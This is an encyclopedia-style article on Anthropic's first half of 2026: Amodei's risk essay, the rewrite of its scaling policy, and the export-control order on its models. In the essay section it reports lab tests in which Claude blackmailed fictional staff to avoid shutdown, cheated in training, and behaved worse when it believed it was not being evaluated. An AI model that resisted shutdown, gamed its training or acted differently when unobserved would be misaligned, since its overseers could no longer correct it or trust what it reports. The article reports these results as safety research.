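# Anthropic's safety-leader paradox in the first half of 2026

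## The Next Web's account and the paradox it describes

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

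Anthropic is the AI company best known for warning about AI. Between January and June 2026 it published a long essay on the dangers, loosened its own safety pledge, fought the Pentagon and withheld a model. It then proposed a way to slow the whole field down, filed to sell shares to the public and released a version of the withheld model. On 12 June the US government put that version under export controls, which legally restrict giving listed technology to foreign countries or persons. Four days later, in The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, Alina Maria Stan recounted these events in order and called the result a paradox.

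### The founding bet

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety and then set out to build the same kind of system. Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, describes this as a bet that starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded laboratories help build it. If so, a careful company that abstains does not stop powerful AI and leaves the most capable systems to people who worry less about safety. By taking part, it can study the dangers on the strongest models, try out safeguards that rivals may copy, and speak to governments from experience.

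To stay at the front of AI development, Anthropic needs vast computing power, and it needs customers and investors to pay for it. In late May 2026 it closed a $65 billion funding round at a reported valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

The bet can also defeat itself, because a careful company's progress may spur its rivals and speed up the race it hoped to make safer. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to do more safety testing and partly because it feared setting off such a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Supporters of the bet can take this as evidence that abstaining changes little, while critics can reply that Anthropic has competed in the race ever since.

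### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time, so it can lose the label within months. Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting dangerous help from such a model. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also add separate systems, such as a safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous.

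The two models at the centre of the June events, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model and differ mainly in these outer controls (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. It offered Mythos 5, which runs without some of those constraints, only to vetted organisations.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. AI for Humans, a newsletter for general readers, compared it to talking one's way past a bouncer and added that every model has them. How much a jailbreak matters depends on its reach. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour and may give users nothing they could not get from an older model. The difference became important in June. Anthropic said testers had spent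 thousands of hours attacking the two models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. In its statement on the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one.

### The timeline of 16 June

The Next Web's account begins in January with *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's 19,000-word essay on the risks of powerful AI. In February Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has published since 2023 on the safeguards it needs before training or releasing stronger models. Days later the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain defence work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software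 flaws in testing, but kept it from the public. The share filing, the slowdown paper, the release of Fable 5 and the government's order all came within twelve days in June.

Stan credits the framing to "the BI piece that prompted this timeline" (BI usually stands for Business Insider). She gives no title, author or date for the piece, and only two paraphrases of its argument. One is that the people most qualified to warn about advanced AI also stand to make trillions from creating it. The other is that the real difficulty is who gets to decide what "safe enough" means. Stan puts these separate complaints, about motive and authority, under the single heading "The paradox", along with her own about abandoned commitments.

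The Next Web gets some details wrong, and a few of the mistakes change the story. The plainest is the order of the share listing and the release of Fable 5. The article dates the filing to 1 June and the release to 9 June, yet its closing passage has Anthropic releasing the model "four days before filing for an IPO" (an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on the stock market). The release came eight days after the filing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives the correct order, as does The Next Web's own earlier piece. The number may have come from the four-day gap between the dates Stan gives for the slowdown paper and the release. The reversed order makes it appear that Anthropic released a dangerous product to impress investors. That motive is still possible under the correct order, since the shares would not trade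 until November and a strong product could only help, but the dates alone no longer suggest it.

Stan also traces the government's concern to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Two days before Stan's timeline appeared, Nolan had relayed reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the alarm with senior officials (*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, 2026). Nolan later identified tests by Amazon's researchers as the trigger (*The week that changed AI*, 2026). Anthropic's statement also refers to a report that the company had reviewed.

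The order barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic switched them off for everybody because it had no practical way to check every user's nationality, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The Next Web explains this correctly in the body of its article, but its opening and conclusion say the White House "shut it all down". American customers lost access either way, but the difference matters for understanding what officials wanted. A bar on foreigners suggests they were worried about adversaries getting hold of the models, whereas a general shutdown would suggest they were worried about anyone having them.

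The piece is similarly loose when it says that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause and "watched the government impose an uncoordinated one". The order restricted who could use two finished models, whereas the paper was about building new ones. The paper also asked only for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Stan's wording is stronger than the paper's, as is the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), which described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development".

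The timeline gives two dates a day late. Amodei's essay came out on Monday 26 January, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) shows, and the slowdown paper was already public on 4 June, when InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) covered it. The timeline also omits the harshest complaint and the outside opposition to the order, both of which Stan had reported the day before. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) described accusations of "recklessness" and a demand from more than 100 cybersecurity experts that the government reverse its decision.

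With the dates corrected, and with the two weeks that followed the timeline added, the half-year looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | Episode |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| February | Anthropic loosens its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Days later | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to about 50 vetted partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws |
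| 1 June | Anthropic files confidential papers for a share listing |
| 4 June | Its paper on slowing or pausing frontier development is public |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes an essay arguing that policy lags far behind AI |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts both models under export controls; Anthropic disables them for all users |
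| 15 June | Anthropic staff and Commerce officials hold talks in Washington |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved US organisations and for vetted foreign nationals |
| 30 June | The government lifts the ban; users regain access on 1 July |

### Three claims in one word

Anthropic was indisputably building the technology it warned was dangerous, in 2021 as much as in 2026. The company's answer is its founding bet. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls what is coming "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, then building AI and warning about it are consistent, but Anthropic is one of the handful of companies helping to make it inevitable.

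Critics pressed this hardest in November 2026, just before the shares went on sale. The statement in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns such systems could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The word "first" is damaging because the bet justifies a place at the frontier, but justifying the lead takes further argument. By The Next Web's account, Fable 5 briefly gave Anthropic that lead among publicly available models. Later that month, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a bitter split between the newly listed company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

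On a more cynical reading, the warnings are advertising and there is no tension. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the long-standing charge of "doom marketing", that Anthropic hypes its products by calling them dangerous. The slowdown paper fits this reading awkwardly, because a company about to sell shares would seem to gain little by suggesting that its industry might stop, an oddity that InvestmentNews remarked on. But Anthropic favoured a slowdown only if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it, so the company gave up nothing by proposing it as long as those conditions went unmet. The Next Web accused OpenAI of the same contradiction, and OpenAI filed its own listing papers on 8 June.

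The charge that Anthropic loosened its own limits while warning about AI is narrower, and it can be checked against documents because the company wrote the limits down. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarized the old pledge as saying that if the company believed its tools' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, it "would stop building them". Anthropic's founding bet, that the world is safer with the company at the frontier, includes no such condition and will always make a promise to stop hard to keep. In February, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* magazine much the same reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

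In April, two months after changing its written pledge, Anthropic still kept its most capable model off the market. Stan writes in her introduction that Anthropic "released that model anyway", but she acknowledges in her entry for 9 June that the model it sold that month had additional safeguards. Whether the release counts as a retreat in practice depends on how well those safeguards worked.

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume hypocrisy. Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. On that view, sincerity makes the loosening easy because people certain of their own good intentions feel less need for a rule that binds them. This psychological claim is hard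 to prove, but it fits the February change at least as well as greed does.

The remaining claim is that Anthropic asked for government power over AI and was then hurt by that power. This holds only if the power Anthropic asked for resembles the power officials used. In his essay of 10 June, Amodei listed what Anthropic and other safety advocates had sought until then: transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effects on labour. He judged these "not enough" and argued that Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable. Two days later, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's own models. This is ironic, but these controls only partly resemble the ones Anthropic had sought. Chip controls limit the hardware foreign rivals can buy, while the June order limited who could use a product already on sale. The Pentagon dispute fits the claim even less well, since it arose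 from terms Anthropic set for a customer, not from any request for regulation.

The Next Web also tries to explain the irony, and gives two causes that are in tension. The subtitle calls the affair "a crisis of its own making", which would put the fault in how Anthropic built, released or defended Fable 5. The conclusion says that being the safety-conscious laboratory "earns you a target", which would put the fault in officials' hostility and make the jailbreak close to a pretext. To support the idea of a target, Stan cites the Pentagon's deals with competitors willing to accept fewer restrictions. Those deals bear on the February quarrel, but they are weak evidence about the June order, which came from the Commerce Department after a warning from Amazon.

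## The January essay on the dangers of powerful AI

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal website on 26 January 2026. Frazier (2026) assessed the essay's proposals that afternoon in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published on the legal site Lawfare.

The 38-page essay is a companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on what AI might do for health, prosperity and peace. This time he wanted to "jolt people awake" to the dangers. He also set out to avoid "doomerism", by which he mainly meant quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, to admit that he might be wrong, and to ask governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". This last rule largely explains why he combined such alarming forecasts with rather small requests.

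### Powerful AI and when it might arrive

The warnings concern what Amodei calls "powerful AI", not the chatbots of January 2026. Such a system would probably resemble today's language models but be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It could do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer and an internet connection, and it could work on a task alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, though it could control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about.

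He thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further, and saw a very strong chance of it arriving within a few years. One reason was the record of "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. The other was a feedback loop in which AI, already writing much of Anthropic's code, sped up work on the next models. He believed AI might be a year or two from building its successors without human help.

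Both reasons assume that a trend will continue, and Amodei concedes that it might not. His forecasting record is mixed. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recalled Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This largely came true inside Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was 20% to 40%. Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than Amodei, but his *On The Adolescence of Technology* put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%.

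### Five classes of risk

Amodei begins with AI systems that act on their own against human interests. He argues that developers "grow" models more than they build them, so models pick up strange traits that nobody intended. Some of those traits will be persistent and some destructive, and the combination could be catastrophic in a very capable system. He rejects both the view that models only do as they are told and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power.

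Amodei's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's laboratory tests. In one, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway and then, by his account, decided it must be a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. Testing before release may miss such problems, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, its behaviour got worse.

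Amodei proposes training models on a "constitution", a document of values and principles. He also wants researchers to examine models' inner workings for faults that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Companies, he argues, should monitor models in use and publish what they find. He wants laws as well, because one careless company could endanger everybody.

The next class of danger is misuse for destruction. Few people now have both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the skill to do it. Someone able to make a plague is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose, while a "disturbed loner" lacks the training. An AI model that coached a novice through weeks of difficult work would remove that protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is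 that the people who might want such weapons may lack the patience or inclination to make them, but he considers this "very flimsy protection".

To guard against biological attacks, he favours classifiers that block dangerous answers and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He also supports work on vaccines and air purification, but expects less from it because a disease can spread faster than any response.

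Amodei wrote much less about cyberattacks, which he thought were less lethal than biological attacks and easier to defend against. Less than three months later, Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability. In a footnote on jailbreaks, Amodei wrote that getting one dangerous fact out of a model does not defeat classifiers built to stop sustained, step-by-step help. Anthropic made much the same distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks in June, so it did not invent the distinction for its dispute with the government.

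Amodei worries even more about governments and other large organisations using AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Drone swarms, automated surveillance and personalised propaganda would require the cooperation of far fewer people. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies.

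Anthropic's chief executive proposes denying China the hardware, arming democracies with AI, and limiting what democracies may do with it. He argues that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, but thinks fully autonomous weapons have legitimate defensive uses, though they call for great caution. Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon therefore followed a position he had already published, although he had opposed mass surveillance more firmly than autonomous weapons.

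Amodei repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but he doubts that office workers will have a similar option, because AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once and will also be good at the new jobs that usually appear when old ones are automated. He also fears the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of US output, which would be some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei argues that ordinary citizens will lose much of their influence over government if the economy no longer needs most people's work. He suggests collecting better data on job losses, encouraging businesses to do more with the same staff, large-scale philanthropy and progressive taxation, but regards all of these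 as ways to gain time.

The last class covers indirect effects, such as drastic changes to human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI and a loss of purpose when machines do everything better. He proposes little here beyond building AI that serves people's long-term interests and using it to anticipate the problems.

### What Amodei asked of governments

Amodei thought a competent official might call powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century. He asked governments for the following:

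- Transparency laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices and the problems they find. His examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported. They exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.
- A ban on selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He called this perhaps the most important single action available.
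- Compulsory gene-synthesis screening, stronger legal protection against AI surveillance (possibly through a constitutional amendment), and progressive taxes that might target AI companies.
- Stronger rules later, in proportion to the evidence. He thought the time for targeted rules on biological weapons might be approaching.

He argued against going further at once because regulation can destroy economic value and binds people who doubt the risks and may be right. He added that rules for a fast-moving technology often fail to achieve their purpose, wasting effort on "safety theater" and provoking a backlash. He drew partly on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, where the company had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important beforehand and "silly in retrospect". Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise within a month of the essay.

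Amodei rejected even more firmly the idea of stopping AI or slowing it substantially, which he called "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped. He thought the most that was possible was a "slight moderation", in which chip controls gave democracies a few years' lead and therefore time to build more carefully. Anthropic's call in its June paper for an option to slow or pause was therefore a real change of emphasis.

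*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same dangers and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation will do. The disagreement is largely about whether rivals could verify and enforce a deal. Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce one, but he asserted this in a sentence and didn't examine how inspections might work.

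His demand for more evidence drew a different objection from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Stewart accused the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. He argued that companies should have to show that their projects will not destroy the world, but they instead ask critics for definitive proof of disaster. Amodei accepts part of this burden, since he says a credible risk is enough to justify heavy costs for Anthropic itself, but he asks for stronger evidence before governments impose costs on everyone.

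### AI companies and the money

Amodei found it "somewhat awkward" to put AI companies on his list of possible tyrants. They control the data centres, the best models and most of the expertise, and some have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users, whom they could try to "brainwash". He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, could restrain them. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, for example, or let individuals use vast computing power without oversight. In February, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Amodei's unease about a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future.

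In the essay's bleakest passage, Amodei writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", which makes it hard for governments to impose even simple restraints. He calls this "the trap". Axios summarised the passage as a warning that AI leaders will be tempted to play down the risks and hide red flags. That is a fair inference, but Amodei's own point is mainly political. He argues that technology companies are reluctant to criticise a government whose favour they need, and that the government has come to depend on their spending for growth.

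Amodei also gives an example of how money can weaken safety inside a company. In some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons make up close to 5% of the cost of running the model. No law requires them, so a competitor could save money by switching its own off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted in February that Anthropic itself struggled to balance safety with profits.

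### Reception

The response to the essay was mixed, although The Next Web describes it as "well-received". Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, praised Amodei's preference for limited, evidence-based rules. He also advised lawmakers to be somewhat sceptical, given Amodei's financial stake, and noted that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Kahn thought the remedies were more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had been giving for years.

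People who fear AI more than Amodei does were less pleased. Mowshowitz thought the essay good in many respects but accused him of caricaturing the pessimists. Amodei had written that their case assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused" on a single goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Mowshowitz added that power is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky's reply answers this objection to the pessimists, but not Amodei's broader one, that nobody can work out from first principles how a model will behave after training in millions of different environments.

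Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the trading company Robinhood, told Amodei he was worried about the wrong apocalypse and argued that the real danger was the concentration of economic power among AI's backers. Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, agreed about the danger but noted that Robinhood would profit if ordinary investors could buy into AI start-ups. Tenev's and Amodei's views were closer than the exchange suggests, since Amodei had devoted part of the essay to the same problem.

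### The marketing charge and Amodei's reply

Several commentators thought the essay also served as advertising. Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* was the bluntest, arguing that AI leaders gain by frightening investors because a technology that could devastate humanity must also be immensely valuable. Quartz allowed that Amodei might be sincere but called the essay a "positioning statement" with "marketing-grade" timing, since Claude received a software update the same day. Kahn called it both a heartfelt call to action and "a novella-length marketing message", and noted how often Amodei presented Claude's constitution, a selling point over its rivals, as a protection against the risks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a political version of the charge, accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering.

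Amodei answered in February on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," he said, according to Angelo's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. He added that calling one's own models dangerous was "not an effective marketing strategy".

The claim that the fear is only a sales pitch is weak. A software update on the same day is little evidence for it, and Amodei had voiced the same worries for years. His staff appear to share them. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced AI, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. Marks is not a neutral witness, but a company running a cynical campaign would not need its own researchers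 to believe the message.

The essay's policy requests are weaker evidence of good faith, because most would put little burden on Anthropic. Transparency laws would require rivals to do what Anthropic says it already does, and chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. The possible tax on AI companies is the main exception.

But Amodei's reply claims too much. According to Kahn, Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large corporate customers, because many of the steps that make a model less dangerous also make it more reliable. The warnings are a large part of how those customers come to know Anthropic as the careful company, even if, as Amodei could answer, they are paying for the reliability and not for the warnings. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist,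 went further and accused Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

The essay contains evidence that is awkward for Amodei. He wrote that people had told him advocating regulation and export controls, contrary to government policy, could bring Anthropic unfavourable treatment. He answered that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. Demand for Claude, rather than outspokenness, could explain the rise, but the rise still counts against the idea that speaking out was bad for business.

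The people who warned him about unfavourable treatment also had a point. In late July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, including the one with the Pentagon. Anthropic's outspokenness had hurt its standing in Washington, but its May funding round showed that it had not driven investors away.

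## The February change to Anthropic's safety pledge

On 24 February 2026, four weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards were not ready. It now promised mainly to report publicly on the dangers and kept a duty to delay in only two narrow situations.

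### How the original policy worked

The policy required Anthropic to have certain protections in place if a model could do certain dangerous things. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and modelled the scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

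Just having a dangerous model carries a risk, because thieves might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic therefore had to tighten its security before training an ASL-3 model, and to pass tests against misuse before releasing one. It would test models regularly during training, with the tests set to give early warning. If a model failed a test before the next level's security was ready, training had to pause. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

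The company rewrote the rules in October 2024 and adjusted them twice in 2025. The last version before the February change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), paired "capability thresholds" with "required safeguards". A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed ASL-3 protections, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and theft by criminals, terrorists and most other non-state groups. A model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would need ASL-4, which Anthropic planned to define later. Two further thresholds concerned AI research. The lower was the ability to do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job. The higher was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically, and a model that reached it required security against state-backed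 thieves.

If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready when a model needed them, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and never had to pause.

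In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic ruled out relaxing its standards on the grounds that other companies' models were already dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the second version widened this exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This change came close to reversing the 2023 footnote, but Anthropic did not include it in its list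 of that version's notable changes.

### What Anthropic dropped, recommended and added

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No such promise; Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| Weapons within reach of novices | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better for chemical and biological weapons, whatever rivals do |
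| Weapons beyond today's | ASL-4 protections, still undefined | Protections of ASL-3 strength across more uses; anything stronger is a recommendation to the industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A written safety case at the lower threshold; security against states at the higher | A single high threshold, with research projects, monitoring and reports; security against states is a recommendation |
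| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Reports on models' abilities and behaviour; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, no fixed threshold | No category |
| Safety goals | No public list | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap, not binding |
| Risk reporting | Summaries when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
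| Outside scrutiny | Expert advice; a yearly check on procedure | The yearly check, plus public review of Risk Reports in limited circumstances |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. It recommends that developers at the highest threshold be able to argue convincingly that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with their models. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

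Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. The change reduced what the company would have to do as its models grew more dangerous. The removal of cyberattacks looks odd given that Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview six weeks later. Version 2.2 had at least listed cyberattacks for further study and suggested restricting access to models that posed this danger.

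Anthropic published its first roadmap and Risk Report along with the policy. Anthropic (2026) reported in its revision log on 2 April that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how its data-retention policies could better support its safeguards. These achievements are modest compared with the old requirement to have strong security working before training continued, but the update shows that Anthropic was reporting its progress publicly, as it had promised.

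The Risk Reports matter more. In them, Anthropic must say when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If it goes ahead with the model largely because others are doing the same, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and lawmakers. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

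Outside review is the weakest of the additions. It is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. No Anthropic model met that test in February, though the company was already running trial reviews. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained in his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that impartial reviewers were hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and may donate to their organisations. In late April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, so management no longer controlled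 the process alone.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The Next Web says that the new version "commits only to matching competitors' safety efforts, not exceeding them". This is wrong, and in some circumstances it makes the policy sound stricter than it is. Some of Anthropic's promises, including the ASL-3 protections and the Risk Reports, do not depend on competitors at all. The ones that do are in an appendix, which contains two conditions for delay:

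- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay development and release until it does or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then "meet or exceed" their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

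The appendix also covers individual safety measures. If a competitor adopts a much better one at a cost Anthropic could bear, the company will make a significant effort to match or beat it, but does not have to delay anything.

The first condition applies when Anthropic has no competitor to match, so it does not concern matching. Where competitors are careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay because of them. According to *Anthropic softens safety rules to compete while risking blacklist to fight Pentagon*, *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Anthropic's decisions to pause would now depend on whether competitors had released something comparable. That description is more accurate, but the test is whether a rival will soon develop a comparable model, and it applies only to highly capable models.

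Together the two conditions leave a large gap because they do not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic itself thought this situation likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not commit it to pausing. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, kept the division between company plans and industry recommendations and still referred to commitments that depend on competitors.

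### One case under each version

Suppose a rival releases a model with weak safeguards that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon. Suppose also that Anthropic has an equally capable model but has not finished the stronger safeguards that such a model needs.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have to hold its model back and pause further training until the safeguards were ready. The rival's conduct would not exempt Anthropic from this unless it amounted to the extreme emergency described above, and even then Anthropic could act only after consulting governments.

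Version 2.2 imposes the same duty to stop. But because the rival has passed the threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if it judged that the rival was putting the world at serious risk. The board would have to approve this policy change, and the company would have to publish it, before it took effect.

Under version 3.0 Anthropic could go ahead. The first condition for delay would not apply because Anthropic would not be in the lead, nor would the second, because the rival's safeguards would be weak. Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis of the added danger and extend protections of ASL-3 strength to the most likely routes to such a weapon. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not provide even those protections. If the rival's release played a major part in its reasoning, Anthropic would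 also need the approval of the board and the Trust.

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 might well lead to the same outcome. But version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless it openly changed the rule, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic decide whether to stop.

### Anthropic's reasons

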